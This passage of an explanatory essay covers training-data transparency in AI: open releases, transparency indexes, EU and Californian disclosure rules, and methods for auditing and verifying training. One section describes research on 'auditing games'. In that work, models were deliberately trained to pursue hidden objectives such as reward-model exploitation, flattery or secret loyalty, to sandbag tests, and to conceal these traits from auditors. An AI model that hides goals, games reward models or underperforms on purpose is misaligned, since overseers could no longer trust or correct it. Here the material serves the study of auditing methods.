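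All of this makes it possible in principle to repeat the training, but few people could afford to. The smaller model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each processor. At that rate, a university with eight of these processors would need about three years to pre-train it on the full mix. For such users, the team also released a sample of 150 billion tokens, which would take the same eight processors about four weeks.

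The checkpoints make the third level possible, and researchers use them for purposes the developers are unlikely to have planned. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, the previous generation, saved between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens into training. The study predicted brain activity from the model's internal activity at each checkpoint, and found that a difference between the left and right sides of the brain emerged in these predictions as the model mastered the forms of language. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used checkpoints from before and after the later training stages of several Olmo models, and recorded a hash for each one so that others could check that they had the same files.

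Researchers can't tell from one run's checkpoints which parts of a model's development were accidental. They need several runs that differ only in their random seed. Such runs are rare for large models, so *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also used copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A Stanford team had trained five copies in each of two sizes, each copy with its own seed. The larger size has about 350 million weights.

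### Other fully open releases

Pythia, which EleutherAI released in 2023, is older and simpler than Olmo 3. It includes only pre-trained models, so researchers can't use it to study how later stages of training change a model's behaviour. But its models come in many sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, which lets researchers study the effect of size by itself. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, released a modern suite of this kind in November 2026. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes its five models, which have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and are small enough to study with modest computing power.

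Ettinger and colleagues also count Apertus and Marin as fully open. Outsiders can compare the smaller Apertus 1.5 model's answers with its charter, a written statement of what its developers wanted. Marin, a project led from Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including the failed ones that most releases leave out.

Fully open models can now be large. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the research institute IFM released six models called K2 Horizon in September 2026, the largest with 375 billion weights, along with their data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints. IFM's founder said this would let researchers reproduce the results, but very few organisations could test that claim by repeating the largest model's training.

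The label "fully open" still needs checking in each case. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses it for a release that includes code, settings, "data mixtures" and checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, a data mix means the texts themselves, but elsewhere a mixture may be only a table of sources and proportions, which wouldn't show whether the model had seen a particular exam question.

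*Project Greenhouse* (2026) applies a stricter rule to search agents, which are models that look for information on their own. It doesn't count the agent DR Tulu as fully open, although its training pipeline is available, because DR Tulu started from a model whose pre-training data and recipes are not fully available. The same reasoning could apply to models used as teachers and graders. Olmo 3 began from random weights, but much of its later training depended on the output of models whose training data is secret. A developer would then have to use only fully open teachers and graders, which are generally weaker.

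### What is still missing for reinforcement learning

Pre-training data exist before the run begins, so a developer can publish them as a file. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the data during the run, and an outsider who has only the prompts can't count on reproducing the model's answers. To know what the model learned from, the outsider needs the original answers and their scores.

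Saving the answers generated during training would take relatively little space. If each of the 2,300 steps in Olmo 3's extended run used 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens, the answers would total 23 billion tokens, or roughly 92 gigabytes of text, less than 1% of the size of the pre-training data. Without the original answers, it is harder to trace a behaviour to its source, as Nautiyal found when he had to test attribution on newly generated ones.

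Graders are harder to publish than answers, although a program that compares a number with a reference answer is easy to share. When the grader is a language model, repeating the run also requires the same version of that model and the same instructions. Outsiders can download and run Qwen3 32B, which graded open-ended conversation for Olmo 3. If a developer uses a grader that another company offers only as an online service, nobody can repeat the run once that company replaces the model.

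Training environments matter more for transparency as more models learn by carrying out long tasks with software. Some open-weight developers have begun to share theirs. The electronics company Xiaomi released environments and training software along with its latest models, as well as a small model for others to train in them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues that progress depends on environments that pair meaningful tasks with reliable ways of checking the results. Xiaomi offers these resources as a starting point for new research, not as a full record of what its main models practised on.

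Some training environments can't be published in full. A search agent that practises on the live web will find different pages a month later, and its developers can save only the pages it opened. An outsider could read what the agent found and how the grader scored it, but couldn't find out what the agent would have learned from a page it never visited.

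## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Most people use models from companies that publish far less than the Olmo team. Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has measured what such companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants and many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which appears to be the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies, such as disclosing the size of its training data.

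Of the indicators, 34 cover the inputs to a model: 12 on how the company acquired its data, 3 on how it processed that data, 5 on the data's properties, 9 on compute (the computing power used for training), 3 on methods, and 2 on the model's cost and how the staff are organised. The other 66 cover the finished model and its use.

The average score in the Index was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did worst on the inputs, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. IBM received all 34 points, Midjourney and the French company Mistral received none, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI received at most three each.

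Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data. They earned only 15% of the points in this area, and eight of the 13 earned none. Five disclosed how much data they used. Companies averaged 31% on data acquisition, and only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so readers can't tell how much of any score comes from memorization.

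Companies earned 26% of the points on compute. Nine disclosed who provided their computers, but only IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run took. According to outside estimates, the developers of the models that used the most compute disclose the least about it.

About half of the companies described their training stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier years, and only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model. IBM also put the total cost of a model with 8 billion weights at $10 million. The final pre-training run cost only $2 million of this, so an account of that run alone would have left out most of the work. IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good settings, and the rest on later training and experiments.

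Releasing weights doesn't ensure a good transparency score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26, although people can download both companies' models.

### Why the average fell

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025, but the 2025 figure is not directly comparable because the researchers had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for after pre-training.

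The set of companies also changed. The four scored for the first time in 2025 averaged 21.5 points, and without them the overall average would have been about 49. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted wrote reports about themselves, which contained a lot of new information. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. For the other six companies they scored, the researchers had to search public documents and may have missed some disclosures.

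However, some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stricter questions alone can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 when Amazon lost only two. The figures don't show how much of the overall decline comes from each cause.

### What a score says about understanding

The Index measures openness much better than understandability. A company earns the point for data size by publishing a number, even if readers can't use it. A few indicators come closer to testing understanding, such as whether outsiders could replicate the data from the description, but each counts for one point, the same as naming the company that rents out the computers.

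A developer can even earn a point by saying that it doesn't know something. If a company trains its model on rented machines and has no figure for their energy use, it can earn the point by naming the supplier that has the figure. This is fair to the company and tells researchers whom to ask, but they still don't know how much energy the training used.

IBM's score of 95 therefore means that it answered nearly every question, not that anyone can explain how its data produced its model's behaviour. Olmo 3 has no score to compare with IBM's, because the Index leaves out non-profit developers.

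### What a system card leaves out

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a useful example because the Index scored the same generation of models. It lists several kinds of training data: public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use in training, and data that Anthropic generated itself. It also mentions removing duplicates and names some training techniques, including human feedback and a set of written principles.

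A user can learn from this that other users' conversations may have shaped the model. But the card doesn't name the third parties or give any amounts, so the conversations could be a thousandth of the later training data or half of it. The Index gave Anthropic three of the 12 points for acquiring data and none for the data's properties or for compute. Anthropic earned at most three points for all the inputs together, so it also got none for its account of the training stages and objectives.

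Most of the card reports tests of the finished models. Anthropic earned 60% of the Index's points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing its measures against them, so the card's focus on tests reflects its purpose, not a general reluctance to disclose information. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern at other companies, many of which publish a model card or technical report that omits even basic facts about the model, such as its size.

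### The European Union's training summaries

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" (quoted in the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*). To protect trade secrets, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to another passage of the Act.

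The Commission's template has three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model and gives general facts about the data. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The third covers the data processing that matters for people's legal rights, such as how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal content.

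The required detail is modest. Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three bands, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open-1B, with 400 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, with more than ten times as many, would both fall in that band. Developers other than small firms also have to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A novelist may find a large pirate library on that list, but if her chapters appeared only on a small bookshop's website, the list probably won't include that site.

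The summary also covers only the training content, so a developer can complete it without describing the loss, the graders used in reinforcement learning or the reasons for any decision. The summary helps people judge some claims about a model, but nobody could use it to repeat the training or study how the model developed.

Authorities can see more. According to the European Commission, developers must also draw up technical documentation and provide it on request to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities. Under Annex XI of the Act, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. Businesses that build products on a model receive information about its abilities and limits.

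| Disclosure | Who sees it | How much detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Everyone | Kinds of source, the larger named sources, broad bands for size |
| EU information for businesses that build on a model | Those businesses | The model's abilities and limits |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Methods, design choices and reasons, data, computing power |
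| Californian data summary | Everyone | A high-level summary on twelve topics |

This arrangement is close to what Cofone and Strandburg recommend, which is to give different audiences different information. But only officials learn the reasons behind a developer's choices, and the public needs those reasons to tell a fault from a deliberate decision.

Some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports, unless the Commission classes them as posing systemic risks, meaning possible harm on a large scale. Developers of exempt models must still publish the training summary.

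### What companies have published so far

For most of the first year, large developers ignored the summary requirement. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five others, mostly from open-source developers. Four passed, with top marks for the Swiss model Apertus, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They argued that if small teams could do this, rich companies could too. The argument is persuasive about the effort required, but Apertus's developers also have less to lose from publishing a summary, because they publish their data anyway.

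The duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement could begin. Anthropic updated its summary for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, a day after releasing the model. The timing suggests companies responded to the prospect of fines more than to the duty itself.

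OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. It states that its information on the types and quantities of data also applies to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If a later release behaves differently, users therefore can't count on a new summary to show whether the data changed.

AIAL, an Irish research group, has begun to evaluate the summaries, scoring completeness and comprehension separately. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 100 for completeness and 67 for comprehension overall, but 74 and 91 for the part with general information. Either score can therefore be the higher one, as one would expect if openness and understandability are separate conditions. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries for DeepSeek, Midjourney and Microsoft's Phi-4 between D+ and F, and lists 16 others as still under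 evaluation.

Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that nobody maintains an official list of these documents, so readers first have to find them. Each company chooses where to publish its summary. Google's is a PDF report, Meta's and OpenAI's are completed forms, and Microsoft's is a text file. Maynard found several by working backwards from an academic survey and from the pages where developers share their models. The summaries are public but not very accessible to a novelist who wants to check a dozen companies.

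### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

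The Commission used these powers within a month. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, including about how they train their models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August, describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security. The other went to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, and required them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law. Mondaq gives the figure of more than 30 for the second set alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) seems to give it for both sets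 together.

The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and stressed that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach. So far, the public has learned more from the summaries companies published before the deadline than from the requests.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems publicly available to Californians. Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses at least twelve topics (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). These include where the data came from, when the developer collected them, whether collection continues, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid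 to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026).

The law requires no fuller version of the public document for officials, so a regulator sees only what the novelist sees. Both can learn that a dataset contains copyrighted books, but not how many.

On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to stop AB 2013. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The First limits the government's power to compel speech, the Fifth limits its power to take property, and the Fourteenth guarantees due process, among other things.

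In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The order criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The decision concerned whether xAI was likely to win and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A company with stronger evidence of a particular secret might do better.

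xAI has appealed. In support of California, a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected the appeals court to give its opinion later in the year. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

### Trade secrets

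xAI's argument is strongest for details that took money to discover, such as the best mixture of data. If a company publishes its exact proportions, competitors get the results of its experiments for nothing. But they gain very little from reading that a model learned from web pages, code and licensed news. The argument is good against publishing the recipe and weak against publishing a summary.

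CAIDP objects that xAI claims other people's texts and personal data as its own secret. This objection isn't decisive, because the selection can be valuable even when the texts are public. A better objection is that trade secrecy is a reason to withhold information from competitors, not from an authority that has to keep it confidential. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* adds that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public can know about them.

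IBM's full marks for the inputs show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but not that OpenAI could do so as easily. IBM advertises its trustworthiness and sells models to other firms, which take on some of the risk and may want to know about the data. Still, Wan and colleagues attribute much of the secrecy to choice, because they found large differences between companies in similar positions. For example, DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese developers of open-weight models, but DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for compute and Alibaba earned 11%.

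### Copyright

Companies have a financial reason not to list the books they trained on. Wan and colleagues cite ongoing lawsuits as a disincentive and note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

This justification fails if the training was unlawful, since one purpose of the EU summary is to help owners enforce their rights. It is stronger while the law is unsettled. EU law lets companies mine texts and data unless the owner has reserved the rights. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament in July 2026 that a case on the meaning of this exception was still before the Court of Justice. A developer could therefore disclose its sources in good faith and later learn that using them was illegal.

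Uncertainty is also a reason to require every developer to disclose. When disclosure is voluntary, developers who name their sources attract lawsuits that others avoid by staying silent, even if both used the same books. A universal requirement removes most of that disadvantage, provided that the Commission and California enforce it.

### Privacy

A company can't publish its users' private conversations, and neither the EU nor California requires it to. It can instead disclose that it trained on conversations from consenting users, how many conversations there were and how it removed names.

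In rare cases, even a description of the data can reveal too much. If a summary names a small-town clinic for an unusual disease, neighbours may be able to guess whose records the dataset includes. The developer could describe such a source more generally in public and name it to the regulator. Privacy is a reason to limit who sees the data, and occasionally how precisely a source is described, but it doesn't explain why a company would hide the total size of its dataset.

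### Security and misuse

Disclosing some facts about training could help people do harm. If a developer filters papers on making toxins out of its training data, it can safely tell the public that it does this, and roughly how, but a list of the removed papers would help someone who wanted to poison people find instructions. Similarly, if a company announces in advance which small websites its crawler will visit, someone could plant misleading text there for the model to learn.

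Wan and colleagues tested the claim that security requires secrecy by looking at one of the most sensitive subjects, how companies protect a model's weights against theft. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough about their measures to earn the point, and the researchers think they could do so with little or no loss of security. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Each kind of information needs its own assessment, so this doesn't prove that the rest is harmless to disclose. But it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing how much water a training run used, or which newspapers had sold the developer a licence.

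## Auditing a training process and verifying the developer's account

Everything in a training summary or a system card comes from the developer, and most readers can't check it. An audit is an independent check of a model or its training against a stated criterion. To interpret the result, a reader has to know who did the audit, what criterion they used, what they had access to, and what evidence they collected.

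Suppose a hospital wants to buy a program that diagnoses pneumonia in children, and the developer claims that at least 20% of the X-rays it trained on came from patients under 16. An inspector from a medical regulator draws 1,000 training records at random and finds that 250 belong to children. The true share is very probably between 22% and 28%, so the claim holds. If the developer had picked the 1,000 records, the sample would be worthless as evidence. The inspector checked only the share of children, so can't tell the hospital whether the program diagnoses them correctly.

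### Secret records and false reports

The inspector can do all this under a duty of confidentiality. The hospital gets one sentence it can rely on, the patients keep their privacy, and competitors learn nothing. An audit can therefore succeed without public openness, but the hospital has to trust the inspector.

A public account can be detailed and false. For example, a company might publish 60 pages on its training data, including the code of a filter that removes test questions. If an engineer switched the filter off for the final run to save time and nobody corrected the report, everyone could read and understand the report, but it would be wrong. More detail wouldn't help, because the same people would supply it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers deliberate misreporting, where a developer who has broken a rule about training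 data reports different data to look compliant.

Even when developers publish training data, outsiders still need to know that the model was trained on those data. The published pre-training mix of Olmo 3 is a reconstruction, as its developers acknowledge, so anyone who studies it has to take their word that it matches the data used in training.

Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, similarly distinguish between disclosing information about a system and letting third parties explore it, ask questions and judge the answers. They think disclosure alone allows only a very limited judgement. Both can still count as transparency. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, list auditability under transparency, which makes sense if the intended audience is the auditor.

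The best argument for public openness is that it lets people audit without asking permission. Researchers have found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used public datasets, and no developer had to hire them or agree to their criterion. Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will check, however, and earlier users of these datasets had overlooked the material. When an audit is confidential, the public can't check the work of the auditors, who may be careless or may hope the developer will hire them again.

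### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's level of access. The table applies these levels to the skin lesion classifier that learned to respond to rulers.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could learn about the rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Whether adding a ruler to a photograph changes the diagnosis, if she thinks of trying it |
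| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | How far a ruler shifts the probability of cancer |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model | Whether some part of the network responds to rulers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | How many photographs of malignant lesions contained a ruler, and whether the developer knew |

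Outside-the-box access gives an auditor a different kind of information from white-box access. An auditor with all the weights but none of the documents can examine the network's internals but cannot evaluate its training data or methods. To audit a training process, she needs the material in the last row.

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries because nobody can try every input. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. She could hold 1,000 conversations and still miss this behavior. With white-box access, she could train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. Her classifier's failure would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't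 do this than 1,000 conversations with no sign of it, although a better classifier might succeed.

Information about training helps an auditor choose tests and trace faults to their source. If she learns that the people who rated a model's answers were all of a similar age and background, she knows which biases to look for first. Knowing which tests the developer has already run lets her spend her time on others. Documents may also show whether the developer knew a method was risky when choosing it.

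*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, which lets auditors query the system, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. No training document can guarantee that. Queries also carry fewer risks than stronger access and work the same way whatever is inside the model. The two positions are compatible, since neither says that one kind of access suits every criterion. An auditor only had to submit CVs to find out whether Amazon's program marked women down, but she would want to search the data to find out whether a developer trained on a certain novel.

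Developers often object that an auditor with more access could leak their secrets. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and describe ways to reduce the risk. An auditor could run her tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She could also practise on mock data and then submit her program to run on the real data, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see their clients' secrets under strict contracts and face legal penalties for conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be the greater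 risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

### Auditing games

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed the fault. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran this kind of test with four human teams.

*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a model trained to have a hidden objective. The model exploited systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and concealed that it was doing so. For example, if a reward model gave higher scores to answers that end in a certain way, a model with this objective would add that ending to get a better score, whether or not users liked it.

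The replication shows how to train a model to have such an objective. Anthropic followed the same three stages as the original game, using Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. In the first stage, which resembled further pre-training, Anthropic trained the model on synthetic documents that described 52 errors of reward models, so it learned about them before anyone trained it to talk to users. Attempts to expose the finished model's objective through queries alone failed.

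Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Four teams are too few to show which kinds of access made the difference, and people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. AI systems can, because each attempt starts without any memory of the others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a language model that uses a set of tools to investigate other models. This system found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early hypothesis without considering others, so the researchers ran many attempts in parallel and had the system combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

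Combining the findings is hard because unsuccessful attempts also produce confident answers. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 75% of the time, but the auditor still has to work out which answer is right.

According to Anthropic, interpretability tools and a program that searches the training data by meaning were key to winning. This is good evidence that access to training data helps an auditor, but it may exaggerate how much it helps in practice, because the planted objective came from documents that spelled out the errors one by one. A developer who accidentally teaches a model a bad habit is unlikely to have thousands of documents describing it. The researchers also developed their system on the same game they tested it on, so its score may overstate how well it would do in other cases.

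Sheshadri and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether faults planted through documents are easier to find than others. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder and a harsher method. A language model investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

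| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue, written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many ready-made openings for the model's answers, written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment of internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

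The extra tools could make an audit worse, either because the investigating model used them too little or because it couldn't separate useful evidence from noise. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. With the best tool, the success rate was above 80% for models trained on documents, but most of the tool's benefit disappeared for models trained on demonstrations and then trained not to confess with the harsher method. An auditor who knew how a developer had trained a model would therefore know how much to trust a clean result.

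None of the 13 sets of tools in this study included a search of the training data, which would probably have made the audits much easier. A model trained on demonstrations learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the hidden behaviour, so someone who read 20 at random would see about ten examples.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried the method on models trained to deliberately do badly on tests. It used ten models and one team of auditors, and warns that this isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. Even a team that is right only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of judging all ten models correctly.

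### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor with access to a developer's training records also has to check whether they are true. Training verification uses technical methods to check that the training a developer describes produced the model. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough check, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

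*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a cheaper check, originally so that developers could prove that a model was theirs. It has four steps.

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the settings, which examples the model saw between each checkpoint and the next, and a hash of those examples.
2. The auditor chooses the segments between checkpoints in which the weights changed most.
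3. She loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training from there.
4. She compares her weights with those the developer saved at the end of the segment.

The weights won't match exactly if the hardware adds numbers in a different order, so the auditor allows for a small difference. Choi and colleagues use this measure:

error = distance between her weights and the reported ones ÷ average distance that the two sets moved during the segment

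In the one-weight model from the beginning, suppose the segment starts at a weight of 1 and the developer reports 2.28 at the end, while the auditor's machine gives 2.27. The final weights differ by 0.01 and moved by 1.275 on average, so the error is 0.01 ÷ 1.275, or about 0.008. If the developer had secretly taken one more step, the reported weight would be 2.57, and the error would be 0.30 ÷ 1.42, or about 0.21. A tolerance of 0.05 would accept the honest record and reject the false one.

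If the tolerance is too strict, honest developers fail because of differences caused by their hardware, and if it is too loose, small lies pass. Restarting from a saved checkpoint for each segment helps because these differences have less time to grow than they would over a whole run.

How much a random check reveals depends on how much of the record is false. If a share *p* of the segments is false and the auditor checks *k* segments at random, then:

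chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Share of segments that are false | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If 1% of the segments are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random will very probably find at least one of them. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the auditor has a 97% chance of missing it with 300 checks, and would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a developer who invented much of the record than one who changed a little of it.

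The computation needed for 300 checks depends on the length of the segments. In the pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model, which took about 1.4 million steps, a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would give 1,400 segments. Repeating 300 of them would take more than a fifth of the original computation. A checkpoint every ten steps would reduce this to 0.2%, but the checkpoints would fill about two petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead keep widely spaced checkpoints and repeat any segment the auditor chooses, saving more frequent checkpoints within it for her to sample.

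Small falsehoods can matter. The 5,900 pieces of bad career advice that misaligned a model could fit into a single batch of Olmo 3's pre-training. They would have much less effect there than in fine-tuning, where they were the model's only new material. Fine-tuning runs are usually short enough to repeat in full, so an auditor with a limited budget could check random parts of pre-training and repeat all of the later stages.

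Even a perfect match shows only that the developer's code leads from one checkpoint to the next, so the auditor also has to read the code. Researchers have forged some of these proofs, so passing the check is evidence but not a guarantee.

An auditor may not need to see the developer's secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which the developer gives the auditor only hashes of the data and the weights. Both sides agree on a neutral computing cluster, which receives the real files, confirms that they match the hashes and runs the checks. The auditor learns the results and possibly some general facts, such as the kinds of data in a random sample.

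Governments could use the same method to check one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies it to training that a country has declared under a treaty. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), re-running parts of a training run in a trusted data centre could verify practically every property of the run, including the data, settings and model architecture. It also proposes that individual chips save occasional snapshots of their memory, so that inspectors have a record that doesn't come from the developer's files. It estimates that this is one to five years away.

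### Checking which data a model saw

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues looked for a test that an auditor could apply to every segment. They define a proof of training data as any method for showing which data produced a model. Their method relies on a model being slightly better at predicting text it has just trained on.

Suppose a model's average loss on texts it has never seen is 3.2. Its loss on a text listed for one segment of training is also about 3.2 before that segment, and 3.0 after it. The drop of 0.2 is a sign that the model trained on the text, though the effect fades as training continues. If the developer listed the text but didn't use it, the auditor should see no such drop. A single text is weak evidence because losses vary, but a sample of texts from the segment can show a clear pattern.

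The auditor only has to run the model on these texts, without training it. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens, and the test could detect when they had skipped even a small part of the data they listed. They saw the same pattern in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

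Auditors can fix the order of the training data by requiring the developer to calculate the random seed from a hash of the complete dataset. This seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in the dataset gives a different hash and therefore a different order. A developer who later wanted to claim that the model was trained on another dataset would need one whose order also fit the saved checkpoints.

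The method's main weakness is that it can miss text the developer doesn't mention, because the auditor can only test the texts on the list. She may notice that the weights moved unusually far in one segment and re-run it. In one experiment, a re-run revealed that the researchers had mixed 5% program code into a segment of web text. But a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues say that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. A novelist could use it to confirm a developer's statement that a model trained on her book, but not to disprove a denial.

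The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because it requires the developer to finalize the data before training begins. An auditor could still re-run segments if the developer had saved the model's answers and their scores. Without those records, the auditor can't verify the stage in which a language model learns much of its behaviour towards users.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

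A developer can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. This check doesn't require a trusted cluster or an auditor who sees the data.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and the weights that ensures any later change to them would be detected. The proof must then show that every step of training followed from the committed numbers. Most of the computation in training consists of long sums, and a procedure called sumcheck can verify a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must give an answer consistent with the previous one. A developer who claims a wrong total will almost certainly give inconsistent answers.

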